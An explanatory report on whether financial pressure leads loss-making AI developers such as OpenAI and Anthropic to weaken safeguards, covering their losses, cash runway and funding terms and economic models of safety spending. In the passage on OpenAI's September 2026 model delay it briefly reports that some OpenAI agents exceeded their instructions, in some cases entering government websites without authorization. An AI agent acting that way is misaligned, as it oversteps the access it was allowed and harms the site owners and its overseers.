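# Loss-making AI developers and the incentive to put growth before safeguards

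## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Developers spend heavily to train a model before any customer pays for it, and some cover the gap between spending and income with money from investors and lenders. These companies also make most of the decisions about how to keep their models from doing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. A company that must raise tens of billions of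 dollars a year is therefore largely free to decide how long to test its next model.

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). That same month, it paused training of its most advanced models and held back a finished one, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A new model would presumably have helped persuade investors. By December, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and still had not closed the round.

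When financial pressure and safety conflict, critics expect financial pressure to prevail more often than not. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) sets out their case that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and that developers must outpace one another to earn a profit on the more than $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on expanding AI over five years. That argument mixes pressure from investors with pressure from rivals. The claim about investors has three parts: losses make a developer dependent on outside money, this dependence rewards fast growth, and the developer weakens safeguards to achieve that growth. Each part can be true or false independently of the others.

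Losses do not always make a developer dependent on investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reported that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. A company with that much in reserve can lose money for some time before it needs to raise more. But Anthropic had also signed compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent computing power in future years, of roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. So a developer can come to depend on investors because of what it has promised to spend, even when its current losses are small.

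Companies that depend on investors are under pressure to grow because investors buy a share of profits that a young company has yet to make, and judge it by its forecasts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a startup that fails to grow as promised can lose its backers, after which it probably shuts down or passes to owners who will push growth harder. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and recommends compulsory insurance in the article.) But the investors Landymore describes were unhappy with OpenAI's opaque finances and with how fast it was using up cash. Such complaints could lead a company to spend less and grow more slowly, though the savings may or may not come out of safety work.

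The last link rests on the fact that testing takes time, staff and computing power that could go into the next product. The link is weaker for ordinary errors. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which keeps cautious customers away, and Trout points out that a firm that solved this problem would win business from its rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe earns no comparable reward, because customers cannot easily see the benefit. Trout therefore expects competing developers to work hard on frequent, small failures and to neglect rare, severe ones. Part of the evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measured opinion about the field and does not show what any company spends.

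### Financial terms and types of developer

An *operating loss* is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, which implies an operating loss of about $21 billion if all the spending was operating cost. Anthropic's filing showed a loss of some $80 billion, but Mowshowitz traces it to notes whose recorded value rose with the company's share price, a change that an operating loss excludes. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

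*Cash burn* is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Cash burn can differ widely from operating loss. Paying staff in shares adds to costs but uses no cash, while buying a data centre uses cash at once but is recorded as a cost over several years. Cash burn is the better guide to a company's dependence on outside funding, because it determines when the company must next raise money.

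*Run-rate revenue*, or annualized revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. For a growing company, it is well above actual revenue for the year. According to Landymore, OpenAI told investors in September 2026 that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Its expected revenue for the whole of 2026 is about $35 billion.

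*Compute* is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Developers can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run safety tests, so using them for one purpose leaves less compute for the others. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model, such as testing, monitoring, access limits or delay. OpenAI used delay as a safeguard when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Many developers also publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they must do before training or releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

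Loss-making AI developers differ in who covers their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, so they have to persuade outsiders to fund them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta develops models alongside its social networks, and Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. These three have a parent or sister business that may cover their losses, so their managers negotiate a budget with their own executives. The parent's size also affects whether damages could be paid after an accident. Trout considers it very implausible that the largest listed American companies could not pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, but entirely plausible that many startups could not. Such a startup would be *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the full damages it may cause and so less deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

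The grouping is rough. xAI was also a standalone startup when Trout wrote, though the world's richest man backed it. OpenAI and Anthropic differ widely in their need for cash. Dina puts their operating losses in the third quarter of 2026 at $13.5 billion and $567 million respectively. Standalone companies also differ in their legal duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

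### Two other explanations

A profitable developer might skimp on the same safeguards, because it has rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which markets can produce too little safety, whether or not a company is losing money. First, many harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as someone whose intimate image is generated without their consent. Companies have less reason to spend on prevention when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. Second, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset may face the same choice between speed and safety. Bengio and colleagues add that leading developers have voluntarily adopted some common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work over the long term. They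 mostly describe incentives that companies may face, and do not measure how far companies act on them.

Developers have recognised the problem themselves. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this passage in arguing that developers should work together on safety research. Anthropic is a more telling case because, with $131 billion in hand and positive cash flow, it could afford a delay. Yet Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow the pace of frontier development only if the rest of the industry does so too. This reluctance to go first is more consistent with rivalry than with a need for funds, although Anthropic was also about to sell shares to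 the public and had investors to impress.

The opposite hypothesis is that dependence makes a developer more careful. A company that relies on the confidence of investors and customers could lose both after one serious accident, whereas a large parent company would survive. Some economic theory supports this. The *survival motive*, a firm's wish to avoid failing and losing its future profits, can lead it to spend more on safety if it mainly fears a ruinous accident, but less if it mainly fears poor sales. Trout thinks most AI startups are more afraid of falling behind competitors. Where customers do notice failures, the profit motive can help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that gains from making its product safer, because the businesses that use it then have fewer costly errors and can pay more for access. Tsoy finds that the developer may still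 invest too little because it does not capture the whole gain, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

The idea that dependence makes developers cautious holds for catastrophes only if investors or courts punish recklessness. Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Mills notes that people who expect AI to develop safely also point to civil and criminal liability, but it is uncertain how effective liability can be. Bengio and colleagues observe that it can be difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility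 is spread across the developer, the businesses that build on its model and the people who use it.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

If dependence on outside money weakens safeguards, a developer's safeguards should get worse when its cash runs short and recover after it closes a funding round, even if its rivals do nothing new. Developers with rich parent companies would also test for longer than standalone developers with similarly capable models. If competition is the cause, changes in safeguards should follow rivals' releases instead of funding dates, and profitable developers should shorten their tests by about as much as unprofitable ones. If dependence instead makes developers careful, the companies that most need money should have the strongest safeguards, perhaps most visibly in the months before they seek funding.

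OpenAI's delay in September 2026 fits the last of these predictions, since it came while the company was seeking money. But political pressure, or a judgement that the model was not ready, would also explain it. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization, and Beaumont reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A single delay also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if it had already secured its funding.

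A harder problem is that competition and the need for money reinforce each other. Landymore reports that an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's sale of shares, so a rival's success can make money harder to raise. Trout expects the fear of failure to add to the effects of the race. On that view, the quantity to estimate is how much the need for money weakens a developer's safeguards beyond the effect of competition.

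Trout imagines a law requiring OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's instinct is that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would not behave very differently. This is a good reason to doubt that inability to pay damages is the main problem, but it is weaker evidence about the need for funding, because cash that a company must hold in reserve cannot pay for its next model. The remedy depends on why developers cut testing. If they cut it because investors demand growth, then longer-term funding, or owners who accept slower growth, might help. If they cut it because a rival is about to release a model, the same funding could pay for faster development, and a remedy would have to apply to the rivals too.

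## What AI developers earn, spend and owe

A developer's dependence on investors can partly be calculated from what it earns and spends, but the available figures vary in reliability. OpenAI is privately owned and does not publish accounts. Its 2025 results come from leaked audited statements, its 2026 results from investor documents that journalists have seen, and its forecasts from unnamed people familiar with its finances. Anthropic had to disclose its results to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its 2026 figures are unaudited, but investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing.

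### OpenAI's losses and forecasts

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's 2025 results, based on documents that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the year's revenue. Serving customers cost $7.5 billion, sales and marketing $5.73 billion, and administration $1.57 billion. About half of the spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI and is one of its largest investors.

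The same accounts also report a larger loss of $38.5 billion. Some of OpenAI's investors held warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or interests that could convert into shares. These claims rose in value by $41.55 billion in 2025, the year OpenAI became a for-profit company, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash. Together with the operating loss and some smaller items, this brought the net loss to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of that to outside owners of stakes in its business, leaving $38.5 billion for the company itself. The $21 billion operating loss is the better guide to how much money OpenAI needs. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss without the one-time adjustment closer to $8 billion, but this cannot be right, because OpenAI had lost $20.92 billion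 before making any such adjustment.

Two figures have also been reported for OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors the lower figure, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. This adjusted figure leaves out the shares OpenAI gives its staff as part of their pay. These cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Adding them gives the higher figure, which the Financial Times reported. Revenue grew by nearly half to $10 billion, so the adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue even as the total rose. Stock pay saves cash only while staff believe the shares will hold their value. If OpenAI's valuation fell sharply, it might have to pay people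 more in cash.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple that year, from $35 billion to $105 billion. Dina mentions a July 2026 presentation in which OpenAI put its total burn from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. If that total still holds, OpenAI would burn about $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. All of these figures are forecasts, and OpenAI has already raised the one for 2026 by about $20 billion.

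Investors also had to revise their view of OpenAI's current sales in October 2026, when its run-rate revenue turned out to be $50 billion, not the $70 billion previously reported. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to two ways of counting sales made through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. OpenAI had calculated the $70 billion figure using Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

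The correction changed neither OpenAI's cash nor its losses, but shares in AI companies fell on the news, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The lower annualized figure still implies sales of about $4.2 billion a month, more than the $3.3 billion OpenAI averaged over the third quarter.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and its net loss was $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explained that $72.4 billion of that loss came from notes that rose in value with the company's shares. The operating loss was only $693 million. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that even after $482 million of capital spending, the business took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it paid out. Its revenue for every dollar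 spent on compute also rose, from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company gave two reasons, which Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, and it had recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

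For the same quarter, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19%. This measure leaves out stock pay and the charitable charges (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On revenue of $17 billion, a 15% margin is a profit of about $2.5 billion, so the adjustments total about $3.1 billion. Neither the donations nor the stock pay used cash in the quarter, so the adjusted figure is closer to the change in Anthropic's cash. It still includes the expensive compute, which Anthropic had to pay for.

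Anyone comparing the two companies should use the same measure for both.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result including stock pay | loss of $13.5 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |
| Source | investor documents and unnamed people, through the press | unaudited accounts filed with the SEC |

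Anthropic's figure in the revenue row is somewhat high because the company counts partner sales in full. But the difference between the losses is too large for accounting methods to explain.

Anthropic's main financial exposure is to bills not yet due. Its capital spending is small because it mostly rents compute under multi-year contracts. The amended filing put its compute commitments and similar obligations at $895.4 billion, up from the roughly $800 billion that commentators had calculated a week earlier. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully examined seven contracts in the original filing, worth $630 billion, and found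 that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't need it.

Some of the other contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX, the parent of xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital, which cites SpaceX's filing. xAI is also in a different position from a standalone startup, because its parent earns up to $15 billion a year by renting compute to a rival and raised $75 billion by selling shares in June 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

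Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $100 billion, which Dina calls a record. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, but its market value had fallen to $1.4 trillion by early December.

### How long the money would last

A company's runway is the time it could keep operating without new funding. The simplest estimate is the cash it holds divided by the cash it burns in a year. If revenue falls short, the company burns cash faster and its runway shortens, unless it cuts spending.

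OpenAI's cash is the hardest number to establish. According to Zitron, the company ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, of which almost half, about $25 billion, was cash. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, and the anonymous reference site youraireference.pages.dev (2026) puts the final total at $122 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) reports that by early November OpenAI had also received the first $11 billion of its latest funding round. If all that money has arrived, OpenAI would finish 2026 with 25 + 122 + 11 − 45 = $113 billion. But large investments often arrive in instalments, and if only half of the $122 billion has come in, the figure would be $52 billion.

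OpenAI expects to take in $105 billion in revenue and burn $40 billion in cash in 2027, which implies payments of $145 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and payments stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion.

| OpenAI's runway from the end of 2026 | Revenue triples (burn of $40 billion a year) | Revenue doubles (burn of $75 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All $122 billion received | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
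| Half received | 1.3 years | 8 months |

These rough estimates leave out borrowing and any investments OpenAI could sell, and some costs would fall if customers used its models less. But they suggest that OpenAI's runway depends about as much on growth as on the cash it holds. Doubling its revenue would cut the runway almost in half. The July forecast is consistent with this. It puts OpenAI's expected burn at $278 billion by 2030. Even if OpenAI has received all the money listed above, it has had about $158 billion to cover that burn and would have to find another $120 billion.

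The simple formula doesn't work for Anthropic, because the company was not burning cash in the first half of 2026. A more useful test is whether it could pay for its contracts. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an undrawn credit line, and the share sale brings that to about $247 billion. Suppose revenue then stayed at $68 billion a year, four times the third-quarter figure. MarketWatch reports that compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of the year, so its other costs run at no more than about $23 billion a year. Anthropic would burn roughly $25 billion in the year to September 2027. After that, the contracts require an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the burn would rise to about $71 billion a year and the money would run out in late 2030.

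This result is surprisingly strong for a company with $895 billion in commitments, but it generously assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its existing contracts and that competitors do not force its prices down. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Still, OpenAI does far worse on a comparable test. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and it made the payments planned for 2027, it would use up even the higher estimate of its cash in about 14 months. OpenAI would presumably cut its plans long before then, and safety staff and testing would compete with everything else for the remaining money.

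So Anthropic has enough cash to delay a model for several months to test it. OpenAI probably does too, since most of even the less favourable estimates have its cash lasting much longer than a few months. The greater danger for OpenAI is that a delay slows its growth just before it has to raise money again.

### Money that comes with conditions

Investors usually pay large sums in stages or attach conditions, and these terms can affect a developer's behaviour more than the total does. In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had failed to restructure as a for-profit company by the end of that year. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI brought data-centre capacity into use.

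OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in February 2026: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. It also described a strategic partnership with Amazon and an agreement for Nvidia computing capacity. Amazon and Nvidia sell compute, which is OpenAI's greatest need, so part of their investment may return to them as sales. They therefore have a reason to want OpenAI to use more compute, whether or not that makes OpenAI profitable.

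Amazon's funding for Anthropic has more explicit terms. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a credit facility, recorded in Amazon's quarterly report, that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. It expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares, which now means around May 2029. *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the unused part at $15 billion. Because the milestones apply to Amazon, the facility doesn't require Anthropic to hit a sales target or release a model by a certain date, but it does make borrowing easiest when Anthropic is expanding. The triggers in all these deals are new capacity, a corporate restructuring or a stock market listing, and spending an extra three months on safety tests doesn't bring a developer closer to any of them.

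OpenAI cut the fundraising target for its latest round by a third, and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, after the prices of listed AI shares fell. It has since given investors more time to decide, according to Dina. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and two investors think it might have to list its shares below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that the company has delayed any listing until 2027. Its next few releases will therefore come out while investors are deciding what the company is worth.

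Fixed commitments put pressure even on a company that does not need new investors. A developer signs a contract for compute years before it knows how many customers it will have. The contract gives it cheaper capacity than rivals who rent at short notice, provided sales grow as planned. If they do not, the developer still owes the same amount and has to find revenue quickly by cutting prices, selling to new kinds of customer or releasing products sooner. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company warned investors that it might not grow at all in future. MarketWatch cites an analyst at the research firm PitchBook who would value Anthropic at $1.27 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion, a fall of only about a tenth, if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up.

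### Whether such losses are normal

Many sound businesses lose money at first. A railway or mobile network costs a great deal to build before any customer pays, and its owners expect years of losses. On this view, OpenAI's losses are those of an ordinary company at an early stage, and there is no special reason to expect it to neglect safety.

The 2025 accounts partly support this. Excluding research and development, OpenAI's costs were $14.8 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. The existing business therefore lost only about $1.7 billion, and nearly all of the operating loss was spending on future models. OpenAI's losses have also shrunk relative to sales, from $2.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025 and, counting stock pay, about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's profit in the second quarter is stronger evidence because it shows that a frontier developer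 can cover its costs at least briefly, though it was the company's only profitable quarter in the past seven.

The comparison is weaker for the assets that the money buys. A railway can carry trains for decades after its owners stop building, while an AI model loses much of its value once a rival releases a better one. If a developer has to replace its models every few months to keep its customers, research is closer to a running cost than a one-time investment, and losses may continue after the first models are finished. A railway company that fails also has track and land to sell. A developer that rents its compute has few such assets, and a contract it cannot cancel works much like a debt. Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips, which will give it more to sell in a crisis but require more cash upfront.

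OpenAI could in principle come close to breaking even by giving up most of its research, so it depends on investors largely because it chooses to keep building new models. If it stopped, it would lose customers to Anthropic and Google. To that extent, competition causes the losses, and comparing profitable and unprofitable developers will not fully separate the effect of needing money from the effect of having rivals.

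## Economic theory of safety spending by firms short of money

A firm can be short of money because it owns little, owes a lot, or needs new funds soon. Economists have modelled all three conditions, mostly with polluters and power stations in mind. Each condition affects safety differently, and one can make a firm more careful.

### Too few assets to pay for the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considered a firm that can lower the chance of an accident by taking care. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, H the harm it would do and A the firm's assets. Each extra dollar of care lowers p(x), but by less than the dollar before it. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

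x + p(x)·H

A court may order the firm to pay H, but the firm cannot pay more than it has. If it cares only about its average financial result, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(H, A)

When A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and the threat of damages produces the right amount of care. When A is smaller, the firm stops spending where −p′(x) = 1/A, the point at which one more dollar of care reduces its expected payments by one dollar. The socially optimal point is where −p′(x) = 1/H. Since 1/A is larger than 1/H and care has diminishing returns, the firm stops too soon.

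Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would cost $1 billion and that its probability is 0.1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars.

| Firm's assets | Spending on care | Accident risk | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | $9 million | 1% | $19 million |
| $250 million | $4 million | 2% | $24 million |
| $40 million | $1 million | 5% | $51 million |
| $10 million | nothing | 10% | $100 million |

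The firm with $250 million also takes on too many risky projects. Its own expected cost is $9 million ($4 million for care and a 2% chance of losing $250 million), so it takes on any project that earns more than that, although the full cost to society is $24 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it could never pay for them.

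These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing for accidents, so it has more reason to take that care. In the example, any firm with more than $250 million would then spend the full $9 million, because that would cost less than spending $4 million and remaining liable. The rule helps only if courts can tell how much care is proper, which may be hard for a new technology.

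A firm with few assets also gets a small discount on care. If it pays for care out of the same money that victims would claim, it would have lost that money anyway in an accident. Each dollar spent on care therefore has an expected cost of only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the accident risk. Trout notes that this discount matters little for rare catastrophes. At an accident risk of 1%, it is one cent per dollar.

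Firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on damages they could never have paid. Compulsory insurance restores the right level of care if insurers can observe precautions and adjust their prices. If they cannot, an insured firm has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such rules can shut out firms with few assets even when their activity is worthwhile.

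The judgment-proof result depends on what a firm owns, not on whether it makes a profit. A small firm can be judgment-proof even if it is profitable. A large firm with heavy losses may have plenty of cash to pay damages, and its losses matter here only to the extent that they use up that cash.

### Debts that encourage gambling

Debt gives a firm a different reason to take risks, which economists call *risk-shifting*. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account in a 1976 article, "Theory of the Firm". Suppose a company owes its lenders 100 and must choose between two projects. The safe project is certain to bring in 110. The risky one is equally likely to bring in 160 or 20, for an average of 90. The safe project leaves the owners 10 after they repay the debt. The risky one leaves them 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of 30. So they choose the risky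 project, although it is worth 20 less in total, and the lenders' average repayment falls from 100 to 60.

Without the debt, the owners would compare 110 with 90 and choose the safe project. Risk-shifting needs debt because the owners gain only if someone else has a claim that the firm might fail to pay. Shareholders have no fixed claim, so a company funded entirely by selling shares has no lenders to bear its losses. It may still leave accident victims unpaid, which is the judgment-proof problem. Lenders can foresee the danger and charge more interest or restrict what the firm does, but victims usually have no contract with the firm.

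A firm may even borrow so that less is left for victims, a practice that *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2006) analyses. If lenders are repaid before victims in bankruptcy, the owners can borrow against the firm's assets and take out the cash, leaving little for victims to collect.

Existing debt can also discourage precautions when a firm is close to default. The owners pay for the precautions, but much of the benefit goes to lenders who would otherwise have lost money. Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance* models a firm with this problem that can borrow to reduce its pollution. Private lenders help oversee the firm only if public enforcement reaches a minimum level, which is higher for worse pollution. If the same holds for AI, investors are unlikely to insist on safeguards unless the law makes harm expensive for them.

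*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) found that financially distressed oil and gas firms pollute more intensively. Polluting was a gamble for these firms because it saved them money immediately but exposed them to liability later.

### The wish to survive

The firm in Shavell's model can lose only what it owns today. In 2017 the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric pointed out that when a firm fails, its owners also lose the profits it would have made later, which gives them a motive to keep it in business. If the firm with $250 million in assets also expected future profits worth $750 million, an accident that bankrupted it would cost its owners $1 billion, the same as the harm to society. It would then spend the efficient $9 million on care instead of $4 million. If it expected even higher profits, it would spend more than the efficient amount.

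But a firm can also fail because its profits are poor, and spending money on care makes that more likely. As Trout explains, Evans and Gilpatric found that a firm that mainly fears a ruinous liability may take more care than a firm with ample funds. A firm that mainly fears poor profits takes less care than the judgment-proof model alone would predict. They found the same pattern whether care made accidents less likely or less severe.

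Evans and Gilpatric assumed that a firm's possible profits cluster around a single most likely figure. They recognised that this may not suit a company launching a major product, which might either succeed or fail outright. In that case, a firm's care may rise and fall irregularly as its assets grow. This is a serious limitation when applying their model to AI developers, whose investors are betting on very large profits that may never arrive.

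### Launching now or testing first

In a simple example, a developer needs new funding to survive, and survival is worth 100 to it. An accident would end the company and cost outsiders 1,000. Launching the model now carries a 5% risk of an accident. Testing first cuts that risk to 1%, but the delay makes investors less likely to fund the company. The value of each choice to the firm is 100 times the chance of funding times the chance of avoiding an accident.

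| | Chance of funding | Value to the firm | Expected harm to outsiders | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding uncertain, launch now | 0.60 | 57 | 50 | 7 |
| Funding uncertain, test first | 0.40 | 39.6 | 10 | 29.6 |
| Funding nearly secure, launch now | 0.95 | 90.25 | 50 | 40.25 |
| Funding nearly secure, test first | 0.94 | 93.06 | 10 | 83.06 |

When funding is uncertain, launching is worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 to the firm and testing is worth 100 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 39.6, so it launches. When funding is nearly secure, launching is worth 90.25 and testing is worth 93.06, so it tests. Testing is better for society in both cases, because it reduces the expected harm to outsiders by 40, which is more than the 17.4 the firm would lose from delay in the first case.

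The table assumes that an accident can happen whether or not the company gets its funding. If only a funded company could cause one, testing would still be better for society, by 35.6 to 27 in the first case and 83.66 to 42.75 in the second. With uncertain funding, though, launching would be better for society if the harm to outsiders were below 435, or if customers gained more than 22.6 from having the model sooner, a benefit the table leaves out.

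The firm's choice depends on how much a delay reduces its chance of funding, not on how uncertain the funding is. It tests if its chance of funding after a delay is at least 96% of its chance without one (0.95 divided by 0.99). A company with only a 10% chance of funding would test if investors did not mind the delay, since 9.9% is more than 9.5%. So a company that is unlikely to get funding may still be careful, while one in fairly good financial condition may cut its tests because an investor is waiting for the launch.

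The value of survival also cancels out when a firm weighs the risk of an accident against the risk of missing its funding. A firm worth a trillion dollars has more to lose from an accident than a small one, but its loss from missing its funding is larger by the same proportion. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that a developer will be careful.

Higher damages would not change the decision either, because an accident already costs the owners everything. An insurance premium could, because the firm would pay it before any accident. If insurers charged the full expected harm, 50 for launching and 10 for testing, launching would be worth 7 to the firm and testing 29.6, so it would test even when funding was uncertain. But a company short of cash might struggle to pay such a premium.

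Evans and Gilpatric doubted that insurance would help much and preferred to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this requirement would bring firms closer to closing down, so it could add to the pressure it is meant to relieve. The objection seems right for a developer that has to raise the required money from its existing investors.

### Safety that customers pay for

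The launch-or-test example treats safety purely as a cost to the developer. Tsoy studies a case in which customers pay for some of that safety. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. In the main version of Tsoy's economic model, the provider suffers no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer product.

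The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. Each business can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to produce. If the provider does n units of training and a business adds k, the cost of each unit the business sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly extra training reduces that penalty. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

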